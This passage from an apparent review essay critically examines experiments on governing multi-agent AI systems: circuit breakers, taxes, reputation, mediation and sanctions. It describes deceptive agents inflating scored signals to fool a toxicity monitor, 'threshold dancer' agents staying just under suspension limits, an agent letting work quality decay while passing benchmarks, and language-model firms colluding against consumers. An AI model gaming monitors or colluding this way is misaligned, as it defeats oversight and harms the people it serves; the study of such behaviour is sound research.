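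The circuit breaker suspends an agent when its average toxicity over a sliding window of recent interactions exceeds a threshold. If an agent's last three interactions had probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, their toxicities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.37. A breaker with a threshold of 0.35 would suspend this agent, but a more lenient one with a threshold of 0.50 would not.

### What the simulation measures

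Welfare excludes the governor's revenue, because the payoff formula subtracts taxes, audit penalties and charges for harm without crediting them to anyone. It also excludes any harm to the rest of the system that the agents do not pay for.

Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions. If accepted interactions have an average p of 0.70, toxicity is 0.30, regardless of how many there are.

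SWARM also reports a quality gap, the average p of accepted interactions minus the average p of rejected ones. A negative gap means agents tend to accept the worse offers, which economists call adverse selection. Another metric, conditional loss, compares the average payoff from accepted interactions with the average payoff from all interactions. Savitt's package page describes two more metrics, which measure how consistently agents decide when the same decisions are rerun.

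All these metrics depend on how well p reflects real harm. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge they have not calibrated p against human judgements. An agent that makes no real progress on a task but gets full marks on the other three signals scores 0.6, which gives p = 0.77. That is higher than the 0.742 that honest agents averaged in the paper's robustness check. A skilled deceiver could therefore lower measured toxicity without making any progress on its tasks.

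The robustness check varied the weights on the signals and reported the average p of honest and adversarial agents. It did not report p for deceptive agents, for which the weights matter most.

| Weight on task progress | Honest agents | Adversarial agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.150 |
| 0.40 (default) | 0.742 | 0.098 |
| 0.80 | 0.865 | 0.034 |

Two of the values for adversarial agents are below 0.12, the lowest value the formula can give with Savitt's range for v̂, so the check must have used a steeper curve or a wider range of scores. The averages are therefore only a rough guide to the main experiments.

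They still help explain why toxicity barely moves in those experiments. With the default weights, a population of only honest agents would have a toxicity of about 0.26. The ungoverned baseline has a toxicity of 0.300, so a governor that removed every bad agent could lower it by only about 0.04. Changing the weights has a much larger effect. Honest agents have a toxicity of 0.32 with equal weights and 0.14 when task progress has a weight of 0.80.

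### Seven kinds of agent and seven scenarios

Aiersilan and Savitt define seven types of agent, each with a script:

| Type | Script |
|---|---|
| Honest | Makes good progress, averaging 0.8, with little rework |
| Opportunistic | Seeks immediate payoff; progress averages 0.4 and varies widely |
| Deceptive | Makes almost no progress but inflates the other signals |
| Adversarial | Makes negative progress and tries to maximise harm |
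| Adaptive adversarial | Does the same, but behaves well for a short time after a suspension |
| Cautious | Deals only with agents that have a clean history; some also copy their partner's behaviour |
| Threshold dancer | Behaves just well enough to avoid suspension |

Despite its name, the adaptive adversary is a scripted agent, as is the threshold dancer. Both react to the breaker by following fixed instructions, and neither compares the payoffs from good and bad conduct.

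The seven scenarios are an ungoverned baseline, strict governance, adaptive governance, an attack by adversarial agents, collusion detection, threshold dancers, and a "misalignment sweep" with a larger population. Aiersilan and Savitt ran each scenario for 20 epochs with each of five seeds. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, so runs of the same scenario with different seeds differ only by chance.

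In the attack scenario, the safety mechanisms eventually shut down the whole market. The later epochs had no interactions, and welfare over the whole run was 110.12, compared with 181.38 in the baseline. Toxicity was still 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300, because epochs without interactions are not counted in the average. A governor monitoring only toxicity would therefore not have detected the collapse.

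### The four sweeps

Aiersilan and Savitt also varied one lever at a time, starting from the strict scenario, which has a 10 per cent tax, a 25 per cent chance of an audit, a decay factor of 0.85 and a breaker threshold of 0.35. With these settings, welfare is 108.50 and toxicity is 0.2996.

| Lever | Setting | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% | 136.15 | 0.2936 |
| | 10% | 108.50 | 0.2996 |
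| | 30% | 72.40 | 0.3131 |
| Chance of audit | 0% | 111.89 | 0.2985 |
| | 25% | 108.50 | 0.2996 |
| | 50% | 106.74 | 0.2998 |
| Decay factor λ | 1.00 (no decay) | 117.72 | 0.2922 |
| | 0.95 | 114.23 | 0.2951 |
| | 0.70 | 108.16 | 0.3032 |
| Breaker threshold | 0.20 | 38.21 | 0.3347 |
| | 0.35 | 108.50 | 0.2996 |
| | 0.50 | 143.88 | 0.3327 |
| | 0.65 | 146.99 | 0.3265 |
| | 0.80 | 146.99 | 0.3265 |

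Raising the tax from 0 to 30 per cent cut welfare by 47 per cent and slightly increased toxicity. A transaction tax need not deter harm, but an increase in toxicity is more surprising. The increase is almost five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the agents follow scripts, the tax probably changed which interactions took place. Aiersilan and Savitt do not explain why it would discourage better interactions more than worse ones.

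They call the tax a "pure deadweight loss", meaning value that nobody receives, but part of the measured loss is revenue. At 10 per cent, the tax lowered welfare by 20 per cent. If it took a share of payoffs, as described on the summary page, revenue would account for about half of that loss. If it applied to payments between agents, the revenue could be larger or smaller, depending on how much they paid one another. In a companion experiment, a 15 per cent tax reduced welfare by 15 per cent, from 165.1 to 140.0. A tax on payoffs would collect almost exactly that amount if trade stayed the same, but Aiersilan and Savitt report that the volume of interactions fell substantially. Without the revenue figures, nobody can tell how much value the tax destroyed in either experiment.

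Audits had little effect. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that low audit rates may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties are too weak. The first explanation cannot be right, because toxicity was just as low with no audits.

Welfare was higher and toxicity lower without reputation decay than at any decay rate Aiersilan and Savitt tested. But the gain in welfare over λ = 0.95 was only 3.49, about one standard error, and part of it could be an accounting effect, since decay directly shrinks the reputation bonus in each payoff. The effect on toxicity is harder to dismiss, because the bonus isn't part of that measure. Decay may make honest agents harder to recognise, so cautious agents turn down more of them. This is more plausible than Aiersilan and Savitt's suggestion that decay demotivates cooperative agents, because the agents are scripted and have no motivation.

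The circuit breaker was the only mechanism that reduced toxicity. At a setting of 0.35, toxicity was 8 per cent lower than at 0.65, but welfare was 26 per cent lower. The results at 0.65 and 0.80 are identical to the last digit, so either the breaker never suspended anyone at those settings, or it suspended the same agents at the same times.

At a threshold of 0.20, welfare was lower and toxicity higher than at any other threshold, although Aiersilan and Savitt write that low thresholds sacrifice much welfare "for minimal toxicity gains". The robustness check suggests a possible reason. Honest agents had an average toxicity of about 0.26, so a threshold of 0.20 would suspend the typical honest agent, while deceptive agents that inflate their signals might stay below it. Most honest agents would stay below a threshold of 0.35. But if p were calculated with equal weights, honest agents would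 average 0.32, and many could cross 0.35 by chance, so the best threshold depends on the weights.

### Charging agents for harm

SWARM can also charge agents for the expected harm of an interaction, much like a corrective tax. Each of the two agents pays a share ρ of that harm. Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ from 0 to 1:

| ρ | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 262.14 | 0.315 |
| 0.1 | 229.18 | 0.315 |
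| 0.3 | 163.24 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 97.32 | 0.315 |
| 0.7 | 31.38 | 0.315 |
| 1.0 | −67.51 | 0.315 |

Welfare falls linearly, by about 33 for every 0.1 increase in ρ, as one would expect if the agents interacted in exactly the same way at every setting and only paid more.

Aiersilan and Savitt conclude from the negative welfare at ρ = 1 that charging agents for all the harm makes the system unsustainable. But at that setting, both agents in an interaction pay for the full harm, so together they pay for it twice. The figures are consistent with this. At a toxicity of 0.315, the expected harm is 0.63 per interaction, so two full charges come to 1.26. Welfare falls from 262.14 without the charge to −67.51 at ρ = 1, a total charge of 329.65, which implies about 262 interactions. With the baseline payoffs, these would create a surplus of about 276, close to the 262.14 measured without the charge.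 If only one agent paid, the same total would require about 523 interactions, which would create a surplus of more than 550, about twice the measured welfare.

At ρ = 0.5, the two agents' payments add up to exactly the harm, and welfare is 97.32. Since their conduct never changes, the surplus minus the harm is 97.32 at every other setting too. Welfare at ρ = 0 leaves out the harm, and above 0.5 the agents pay more than the harm. Charging both in full may still give them the right incentives if either could prevent the harm, as with the learned taxes in the Escape Room. But half of the revenue would then be a transfer, and the governor would have to count it as one.

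The same omission explains what the project calls the "purity paradox". According to the *SWARM* summary page, populations with 20 per cent honest agents had 55 per cent higher welfare than fully honest ones. The page attributes this to how the simulation accounts for harm, and reports that the paradox disappears once ρ is at least 0.5. At that level, honest populations did 43 per cent better in a comparison of 21 configurations. The paradox seems to arise because dishonest agents can create harm that the welfare total leaves out.

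### The 40 per cent cost of strict governance

The paper's headline result is that strict governance reduced welfare by 40.2 per cent, from 181.38 to 108.50, without improving toxicity, which was 0.300 in both scenarios. This compares the strict scenario with the ungoverned baseline, but the two differ in more than governance. They have different mixes of agents and different payoffs:

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
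|---|---|---|
| Surplus from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to the rest of the system | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Expected surplus at p = 0.7 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Expected harm to others at p = 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Under strict governance, an interaction of the same quality is worth 18 per cent more to the agents and does 50 per cent more harm to others, so equal toxicity does not mean equal harm. The difference in welfare could also come partly from the mix of agents, since a population with fewer honest members would trade less profitably under any rules.

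Isolating the effect of governance would require running the strict scenario's agents and payoffs with every lever off. Aiersilan and Savitt did not report that run, but the sweeps allow a rough estimate. The table shows how welfare and toxicity changed when they removed or loosened one lever and kept the rest of the strict scenario the same.

| Change to the strict scenario | Welfare | Toxicity |
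|---|---|---|
| Remove the tax | +27.65 | −0.0060 |
| Remove audits | +3.39 | −0.0011 |
| Remove reputation decay | +9.22 | −0.0074 |
| Loosen the breaker from 0.35 to 0.65 | +38.49 | +0.0269 |
| Sum of the four | +78.75 | +0.0124 |

If these effects add up, all four changes together would raise welfare to about 187 and toxicity to about 0.312. Strict governance would then reduce welfare by 42 per cent, close to the headline figure, and toxicity by about 4 per cent. The headline welfare loss may therefore be about right by coincidence, but the claim that safety did not improve at all is more doubtful. Most of the drop in toxicity would come from the breaker, partly offset by slight increases from the tax, audits and decay.

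### The missing combinations

The effects might not add up. The tax and the breaker show what is missing:

| Welfare | Tax of 10% | No tax |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker at 0.35 | 108.50 | 136.15 |
| Breaker at 0.65 | 146.99 | Not reported |

If there is no interaction effect, the missing value, welfare with no tax and the loose breaker, is 136.15 + 146.99 − 108.50 = 174.64. But a tax reduces welfare more when there is more to tax. Removing it raised welfare by 25 per cent with the strict breaker. If it did the same with the loose one, the missing value would be about 184. The interaction effect would then be about 10, so the tax and the breaker would count as complements. If all four levers had proportional effects, removing the tax, audits and decay and loosening the breaker would give a welfare of about 206 instead of 187.

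The sweeps also suggest that keeping the breaker at 0.35 but dropping the tax and reputation decay would work better than strict governance. If the effects are additive, welfare would be about 145 and toxicity about 0.286. Welfare would then be nearly the same as in the sweep with the breaker at 0.65, and toxicity would be much lower. This prediction is untested. Removing the tax could increase interactions, which would give the breaker more evidence about each agent but also give bad agents more chances to do harm before being suspended. Decay may affect the breaker less, because in SWARM it responds to recent toxicity, not to the reputation score.

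A factorial design would have settled these questions with fewer runs. The sweeps used 19 settings with five seeds each, or 95 runs. Testing all 16 combinations of four on/off levers with five seeds each would take 80. Each combination of tax and breaker would then appear in 20 runs. Welfare typically varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 10, so the standard error of the interaction effect between tax and breaker would be about 4.5, and an effect of 10 would be just large enough to detect.

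Neither the paper nor the project's web pages report a factorial sweep. The developers, who publish on GitHub as swarm-ai-safety, may have run one without writing it up, since the software has tools for parameter sweeps and they keep experiment runs in a separate public repository.

### Agents that stay near the threshold

The threshold-dancer scenario had the highest welfare of the seven, at 354.80, but also a toxicity of 0.353. None of its five runs met the success criteria, which included a limit on toxicity.

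The threshold dancers' welfare is high largely because the measure leaves out harm to others. If payoffs consisted only of the surplus, a welfare of 354.80 at this toxicity would come with about 266 of harm, leaving 89. The same calculation leaves 82 for the baseline, so almost all of the threshold dancers' advantage disappears.

Aiersilan and Savitt argue that the scenario shows how agents can exploit fixed thresholds, as in the earlier examples with reputation scores and suspensions. But the paper describes the scenario inconsistently. In the discussion, the agents stay just below a toxicity of 0.35, but the table of settings lists a threshold of 0.80. At that threshold, an agent could behave far worse than 0.35 and never risk suspension. The appendix also defines the script as keeping p just above the threshold, which at 0.80 would mean a toxicity below 0.20, or very good conduct.

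The scenario therefore shows what can happen under a lenient breaker, but not how well a strict one would work against the same agents. Aiersilan and Savitt recommend instead a response that grows with the level of risk, but they did not test it on this population.

A companion experiment gives better evidence that continuous measurement helps to detect gradual decline. Over 20 epochs and 579 interactions, one agent cut its costs by 98 per cent by letting the quality of its work fall. It kept passing tests based on its acceptance rate and on a fixed benchmark, but measures based on p, such as the trend in toxicity, revealed the decline. A governor could use such a measure to trigger a tax, a lower reputation score or a suspension.

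### What changes when agents can respond

The sweep of ρ could not have shown deterrence because its agents were scripted. The experiment's design kept toxicity constant, so the result doesn't show that charges for harm fail. Agents couldn't adapt in the other sweeps either, so the breaker reduced toxicity by removing agents, and audits could only collect penalties.

An agent that cared about its payoff would respond to the charge by rejecting bad interactions. With the baseline payoffs, an equal split and no payment between the agents, an interaction is worthwhile for both if

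p > (1 + 4ρ) / (3 + 4ρ).

Without a charge, the agents gain from any interaction with p above 0.33. At ρ = 0.5, p must exceed 0.60, which is also where the surplus starts to outweigh the harm to others. At ρ = 1, p must exceed 0.71, so agents seeking a gain would reject some interactions whose benefits exceed the harm. The average p in the sweep was 0.685, so at ρ = 1 the agents accepted interactions that typically left them with a loss.

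In a companion experiment using Mesa, a library for agent-based models, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge with an acceptance threshold that adjusts over time. At ρ = 1, this reduced toxicity by 34 per cent and raised welfare by 137 per cent compared with fixed thresholds. They report that the adaptive system did better at every level of ρ, and attribute the recovery in welfare to learning agents that improved their work after a rejection.

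This is the strongest evidence in the project that charging for harm can improve both outcomes. The improvement probably comes from removal as well as deterrence, because a threshold filters out bad interactions even if no agent changes its behavior. The results do not show how much each contributed. Measuring that would take runs with the adaptive threshold but no learning, and runs with learning but a fixed threshold. The effect size of 11.3 standard deviations mostly reflects how little the simulated runs varied, and does not indicate whether agents outside the simulation would respond as strongly.

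The companion experiments tested whether SWARM can score agents that run on language models, but did not test whether the mechanisms work on them. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B in Concordia, a framework for simulating social interaction, made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents. Their average payoff was 0.544, close to the scripted agents' 0.551, and their average p was 0.752.

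In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received adversarial instructions in 54 episodes. None of 19 statistical comparisons showed a significant change in behaviour after correction for multiple tests. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as robustness, but acknowledge that a limited budget kept their samples small, so the tests could have missed real effects. Agents told to prioritise safety scored slightly higher on toxicity than the others because the scoring program counted their cautious language as a sign of poor cooperation. A circuit breaker that relied on the same scores could suspend agents for being careful.

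In a market with deceptive partners, GPT-4o mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades. An agent that rejects nearly everyone avoids bad partners but also gives up the gains from trade. The experiment didn't test taxes or reputation scores, but a tax on exchanges would make this problem worse, while a reliable reputation score might help by identifying safe partners.

### The eleven-scenario study

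Savitt also lists *Distributional AGI Safety: Governance Trade-offs in Multi-Agent Systems Under Adversarial Pressure*, a study of 11 scenarios over 209 epochs. The package page summarises its findings but mentions no peer review. Aiersilan and Savitt thank anonymous reviewers in their own paper, which suggests it went through some form of review.

The study reports that the simulated system collapses once adversarial agents make up between 37.5 and 50 per cent of the population. Adjusting the governance levers delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The summary page puts the threshold at 50 per cent. In a population of eight, those percentages would be three adversaries and four, so the figures may look more precise than they are. The 209 epochs average only 19 per scenario, about the length of one run in the seven-scenario paper. If each scenario ran only once, chance could have affected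 where the collapse occurred.

Savitt describes collusion detection as the critical lever. It looks for pairs of agents whose interactions suggest they are exploiting others together. This could catch conduct the other levers miss, since a circuit breaker that evaluates agents one at a time may not detect two agents raising each other's scores. But if collusion detection is critical only when many agents collude, its importance depends on the scenarios the researchers chose.

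The page also says that transaction taxes "reduce exploitation" but lower welfare. The tax sweep supports only the claim about welfare, at least for scripted agents. If higher taxes reduced exploitation, toxicity should have fallen, but it rose with every tax increase from 0 to 30 per cent.

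## Combinations tested on language-model agents

Unlike SWARM's scripted agents, language-model agents can change their plans in response to a fine. Ng and Shen tested such agents in their barter market under eight sets of rules, two of which combine mechanisms.

### A barter market with sixteen defectors

The study appeared in July 2026. Its 18 traders all ran on DeepSeek-V3, and each could produce only one of three goods. A trader lost 1 point of utility for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of either of the other two goods. Consuming its own good earned nothing. A trader that produced two units therefore gained 6 − 2 = 4 points if it exchanged them for one unit of each other good, and lost 2 points if it found no partner.

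When a trader offered an exchange, its partner could accept, refuse, or take the goods and send nothing back. Each trader could deal only with its seven to nine neighbours, and a fifth of its stock spoiled each round, so it had to keep trading. Under every set of rules, traders could send messages and see their own past dealings with each partner. Even in the "communication only" condition, they therefore dealt repeatedly with the same partners and could see who had cheated them.

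Ng and Shen added 4 scripted defectors after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150, when defectors made up 16 of the 34 agents.

The "governance" condition combined fines with suspension. A program checked each trader's last five rounds and flagged traders that defected in more than 40 per cent of their trades, or at least three times against the same partner. It also flagged traders that produced or traded very little. A flagged trader received a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally a three-round suspension. Two clean rounds lowered its penalty level.

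These fines rise with repeated offences but not with the harm, so a trader that takes ten units pays no more than one that takes a single unit. A trader could also avoid both defection flags by cheating in two of every five trades and spreading the offences among its partners.

The "network rewiring" condition combines reputation with exclusion by other traders. Everyone saw each agent's public score, the running average described earlier, and could cut links to some neighbours and request links to others.

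The table shows the average utility of an honest trader per round, added up over the rounds. It leaves out the defectors' payoffs.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50 (no defectors) | Rounds 51–100 (4) | Rounds 101–150 (8) | Rounds 151–200 (16) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1556 |
| Rewiring with reputation | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1288 |
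| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1130 |
| Reputation alone | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

### Why the parts cannot be separated

Governance did no better than communication alone before the defectors arrived, but was ahead by 38 and 36 points in the last two periods. Fines could not reform the scripted defectors, so the protection more likely came from suspension, although the warnings and fines may have changed how the language-model traders treated one another. Ng and Shen did not run the two tests needed to separate these effects, one with fines but no suspension and the other with suspension but no fines.

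Reputation alone gave a total 9 per cent below communication only. The running average responds slowly to new defectors, which may explain part of the shortfall, but a third of it arose in the first 50 rounds, when there were no defectors. The public score may also have added little useful information, since traders already had their own records of past partners.

Adding rewiring to reputation raised the total by 247. If rewiring without reputation would have given X, the interaction effect is

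1352 − 1105 − X + 1209 = 1456 − X.

Reputation and rewiring are complements if X is below 1456 and substitutes if it is above. If the public score lowers utility by the same amount with or without rewiring, X is exactly 1456 and the effects add up. Apart from any effect on defectors, rewiring may also have helped by letting traders look for better partners. Rewiring was already 21 points ahead of the communication-only condition in the first 50 rounds.

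Chance could account for much of this, because Ng and Shen ran each condition once. They also ran each of their six versions of language-model attackers once against mediation, and the totals ranged from 1350 to 1773. Surprisingly, honest traders ended up 14 per cent better off with the earliest attackers than with the scripted defectors. Ng and Shen suggest that these attackers served as extra trading partners, but chance could also explain the difference. If totals can vary by 200 points by chance, neither governance's lead of 79 over communication only nor rewiring's lead of 143 is reliable.

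### Why mediation led

The agents voted on the mediator's rules in advance, as in CoopEval. If both sides of an exchange delegated to the mediator, neither could cheat. Delegation removes the harmful option instead of punishing its use, like closing a road in Braess's paradox. Delegating was free and took one action.

Traders used the mediator for 58 per cent of exchanges, and Ng and Shen report no defections in the rest. They suggest that the option to delegate deterred cheating even when traders didn't use it. However, they do not report how often honest traders cheated one another when they could communicate but had no mediator, so the mediator may not have changed those traders' conduct.

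Mediation probably helped by making exchanges safer or more valuable, not more frequent. Traders made 8,330 exchanges under mediation and 12,563 with communication only, but utility was higher under mediation. Ng and Shen also credit mediation's simplicity with encouraging trade, and traders did make fewer exchanges (2,717) under contracts, which required them to propose, review and sign terms. However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to utility, since contracts produced 93 per cent of the utility of communication only with 22 per cent as many exchanges.

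The prompt may also have helped. It included the line "Delegation is your strongest tool against defection" and advice to delegate when dealing with known cheats. Ng and Shen do not print the prompts for the other mechanisms, so it is unclear whether those contained similar advice.

Utility was distributed less equally under mediation than under governance. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same utility and approaches 1 when one agent has nearly everything, was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under governance. On average, the utilities of two randomly chosen traders would differ by about 44 per cent of the mean under mediation and 14 per cent under governance. Governance also penalised traders that produced or traded little, which may have narrowed the gap. The poorest traders might have been better off under governance even though total utility was lower, but the published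 figures are not enough to tell.

The most damaging language-model attackers reduced mediation's total to 1350. They sent private messages that turned honest traders against one another, and trade among honest agents fell by 29 per cent in rounds 51 to 100. Mediation guarantees an exchange only after two traders have agreed to it, so it could not repair this distrust. Ng and Shen call mediation robust because utility stayed positive, but they did not test the other conditions against the same attack. They also graph mediation combined with public reputation under attack, without giving a total for that combination.

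### Reputation with a choice of partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), Ren, Fu and colleagues present RepuNet, the system that inspired Ng and Shen's rewiring condition. "MASs" are multi-agent systems. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner's conduct in words, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep a link to the partner. It may also gossip about the partner to a third agent. The scores are private opinions, so agents may disagree about one another.

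Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in three scenarios. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In another, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but benefited everyone. In the last, an agent received an investment that doubled in value and decided whether to share the returns as promised. The researchers ran each condition five times and crossed reputation with gossip, so their results show the interaction effect. The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, in per cent:

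| Scenario | Both | Reputation only | Gossip only | Neither | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 93 | 90 | 46 | 9 | −34 |
| Energy saving | 85 | 81 | 29 | 19 | −6 |
| Investment | 98 | 96 | 26 | 17 | −7 |

Reputation accounted for most of the increase in cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, gossip raised cooperation by 37 points on its own but by only 3 when agents also kept reputations. The two were therefore substitutes, partly because cooperation was already near its maximum with reputations alone. The interaction effects in the other two scenarios are small enough to be due to chance. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, so it gave agents few warnings about free-riders.

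These results do not separate the effect of reputation from that of partner choice, because no condition had reputation on a fixed network. Agents without RepuNet also formed and changed links, but only 9 to 19 per cent cooperated, so changing links without reputation was clearly not enough. Ng and Shen tested reputation without rewiring and found that it did not help. This is the condition missing here, but the two studies' games, models and reputation scores differ too much to calculate an interaction effect from both.

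RepuNet was also tested on a population more favourable to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic, whereas all of Ng and Shen's traders were self-interested. The altruistic agents alone cannot explain the 93 per cent cooperation rate, because if all 20 agents played equally often, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperation was 95 per cent for both models with RepuNet, compared with 10 and 25 per cent respectively without it.

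### Sanctions against firms that divide a market

Cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had pairs of language models run competing firms in a simulated market with two products. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, at a cost of 40 per unit for one and 50 for the other. The price of each product was 100 minus half the firms' combined output of it. Without talking, the firms could divide the market by each leaving one product to the other.

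The following table shows what firms and buyers stand to gain or lose in one round. "Competition" means each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's output. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

| Situation | Price | Both firms' profit | Consumer surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 63.3 | 2,889 | 2,689 | 5,578 |
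| Each firm has a monopoly on its cheaper product | 70 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

For the firms, this is a social dilemma. Each earns 1,444 under competition and 1,800 if they divide the market. A firm that then also enters its rival's market earns 2,000 for one round. Repetition can sustain the division at a discount factor as low as (2,000 − 1,800)/(2,000 − 1,444) = 0.36. Dividing the market looks like successful cooperation if welfare includes only the agents' payoffs, but it is a harm the governor should prevent once consumers are included.

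Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- Firms had no rules.
- Each firm's prompt contained a written ban on collusion, which nobody enforced.
- A program monitored output and applied warnings, fines and suspensions.

Fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm produced nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competitive production.

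The researchers state that a sanction deters collusion when its probability multiplied by its size is at least the gain from colluding. A firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. A 35 per cent fine takes 630 of its 1,800, so collusion is unprofitable if the chance of a fine in each round is above 56 per cent. A 75 per cent fine lowers that threshold to 26 per cent.

The six pairings used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three matched a model with itself, and the other three matched two different models. The researchers rated collusion in each run from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe), based on how far firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product.

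| Condition | Average rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the rating in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more with it than without it.

The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It blocked another 244 suspensions because the firms had not colluded for long enough. The results therefore depended mostly on warnings and fines, although the threat of suspension may also have deterred firms. The researchers ran a small factorial test of features such as the fines and credits while choosing their rules, but they do not report its results or any results for a version without suspension.

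The information firms received may also have affected their behavior. Under enforcement, firms received a notice each round with their status, their rival's status and advice to diversify production. The written ban included no such notices. A condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much firms were responding to the fines.

### Whether the sanctions helped consumers

The ratings measure how firms divided production, not what consumers paid. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that firms in the experiment they replicated often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That split would count as severe collusion, but it results in a price of 57.5, lower than under the usual competition, so consumers would be better off.

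The reported profits do not resolve this. Without rules, two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, about 28 times the competitive profit for a single round. If runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original experiment, the firms earned only about 55 per cent of competitive profits. Sanctions reduced profits by 16 per cent, though part of that reduction may be fines, which are only a transfer.

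Enforcement therefore clearly changed the pattern of production, but it may not have benefited consumers. The program also detected collusion using the same kinds of measures the researchers used to judge success, and it gave firms instructions for improving those measures. A firm could pass the program's checks by spreading its production while keeping total output low and prices high.

Suspension could also hurt consumers in a market with only two firms, because the remaining firm has no competition while the other is suspended. If the remaining firm maximises its profit within its capacity of 100 units, prices rise to 72.5 and 77.5, and consumer surplus falls to about 1,263, even lower than when both firms divide the market. Fines avoid this problem because both firms keep producing.

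### Whether agents will pay for enforcement

In the market-division experiment, a program handled enforcement. Agents that must handle it themselves may refuse, punish too much or punish the wrong targets. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied this between January and March 2025 with their public goods game, in which agents chose each round whether to join the group that allowed punishment and reward.

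The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens. An agent counts as free-riding in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
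| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The five reasoning configurations contributed less than the four other models, which led Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues to conclude that reasoning can undermine cooperation. But the two groups also differ in other ways. Contributions from o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, though the researchers ran the highest setting only once.

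Joining the group with sanctions did not guarantee high contributions. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always joined but contributed 11.1 tokens. GPT-4o-mini contributed more, although it joined only 59 per cent of the time. The most cooperative models rarely punished others. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in an earlier version of the experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

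Punishment could also take more tokens from agents than they gained by contributing. With o3-mini at high reasoning effort, contributions would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. With punishment, agents averaged 37, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Ng and Shen's traders did worst when they had to enforce cooperation themselves. Under costly sanctions, a trader could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. In the first 50 rounds, before there were any scripted defectors, the traders earned 189 points, compared with 318 with communication only. Ng and Shen blame the low utility on traders that left punishment to others, but if nobody had punished, the traders should have done about as well as with communication only. So either they punished one another or the threat of punishment discouraged trade.

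Later tests on other models have given mixed results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. Sanctions also failed to help in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Being punished in one round had almost no relation to punishing others in the next, so retaliation does not explain the failure. Some models were already punishing high contributors in the first round. The paper treats these findings as secondary and in need of replication.

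Punishment can work, however. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a group that could punish its members and kept contributing more after an initial round of sanctions, without punishing again. The threat of punishment was enough in that case, but one example does not show how often this happens.

### Agents that write their own laws

Agents may refuse to punish but still support rules that bind everyone. Rehm tested this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026). Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds and could propose laws, written as short computer programs, to limit catches, impose penalties, move resources or permanently remove a member. A law took effect if a majority voted for it.

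Rehm based the simulation on GovSim, an existing fishing game for language-model agents. After each round, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed 7 fish per round and permanently left the game if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings.

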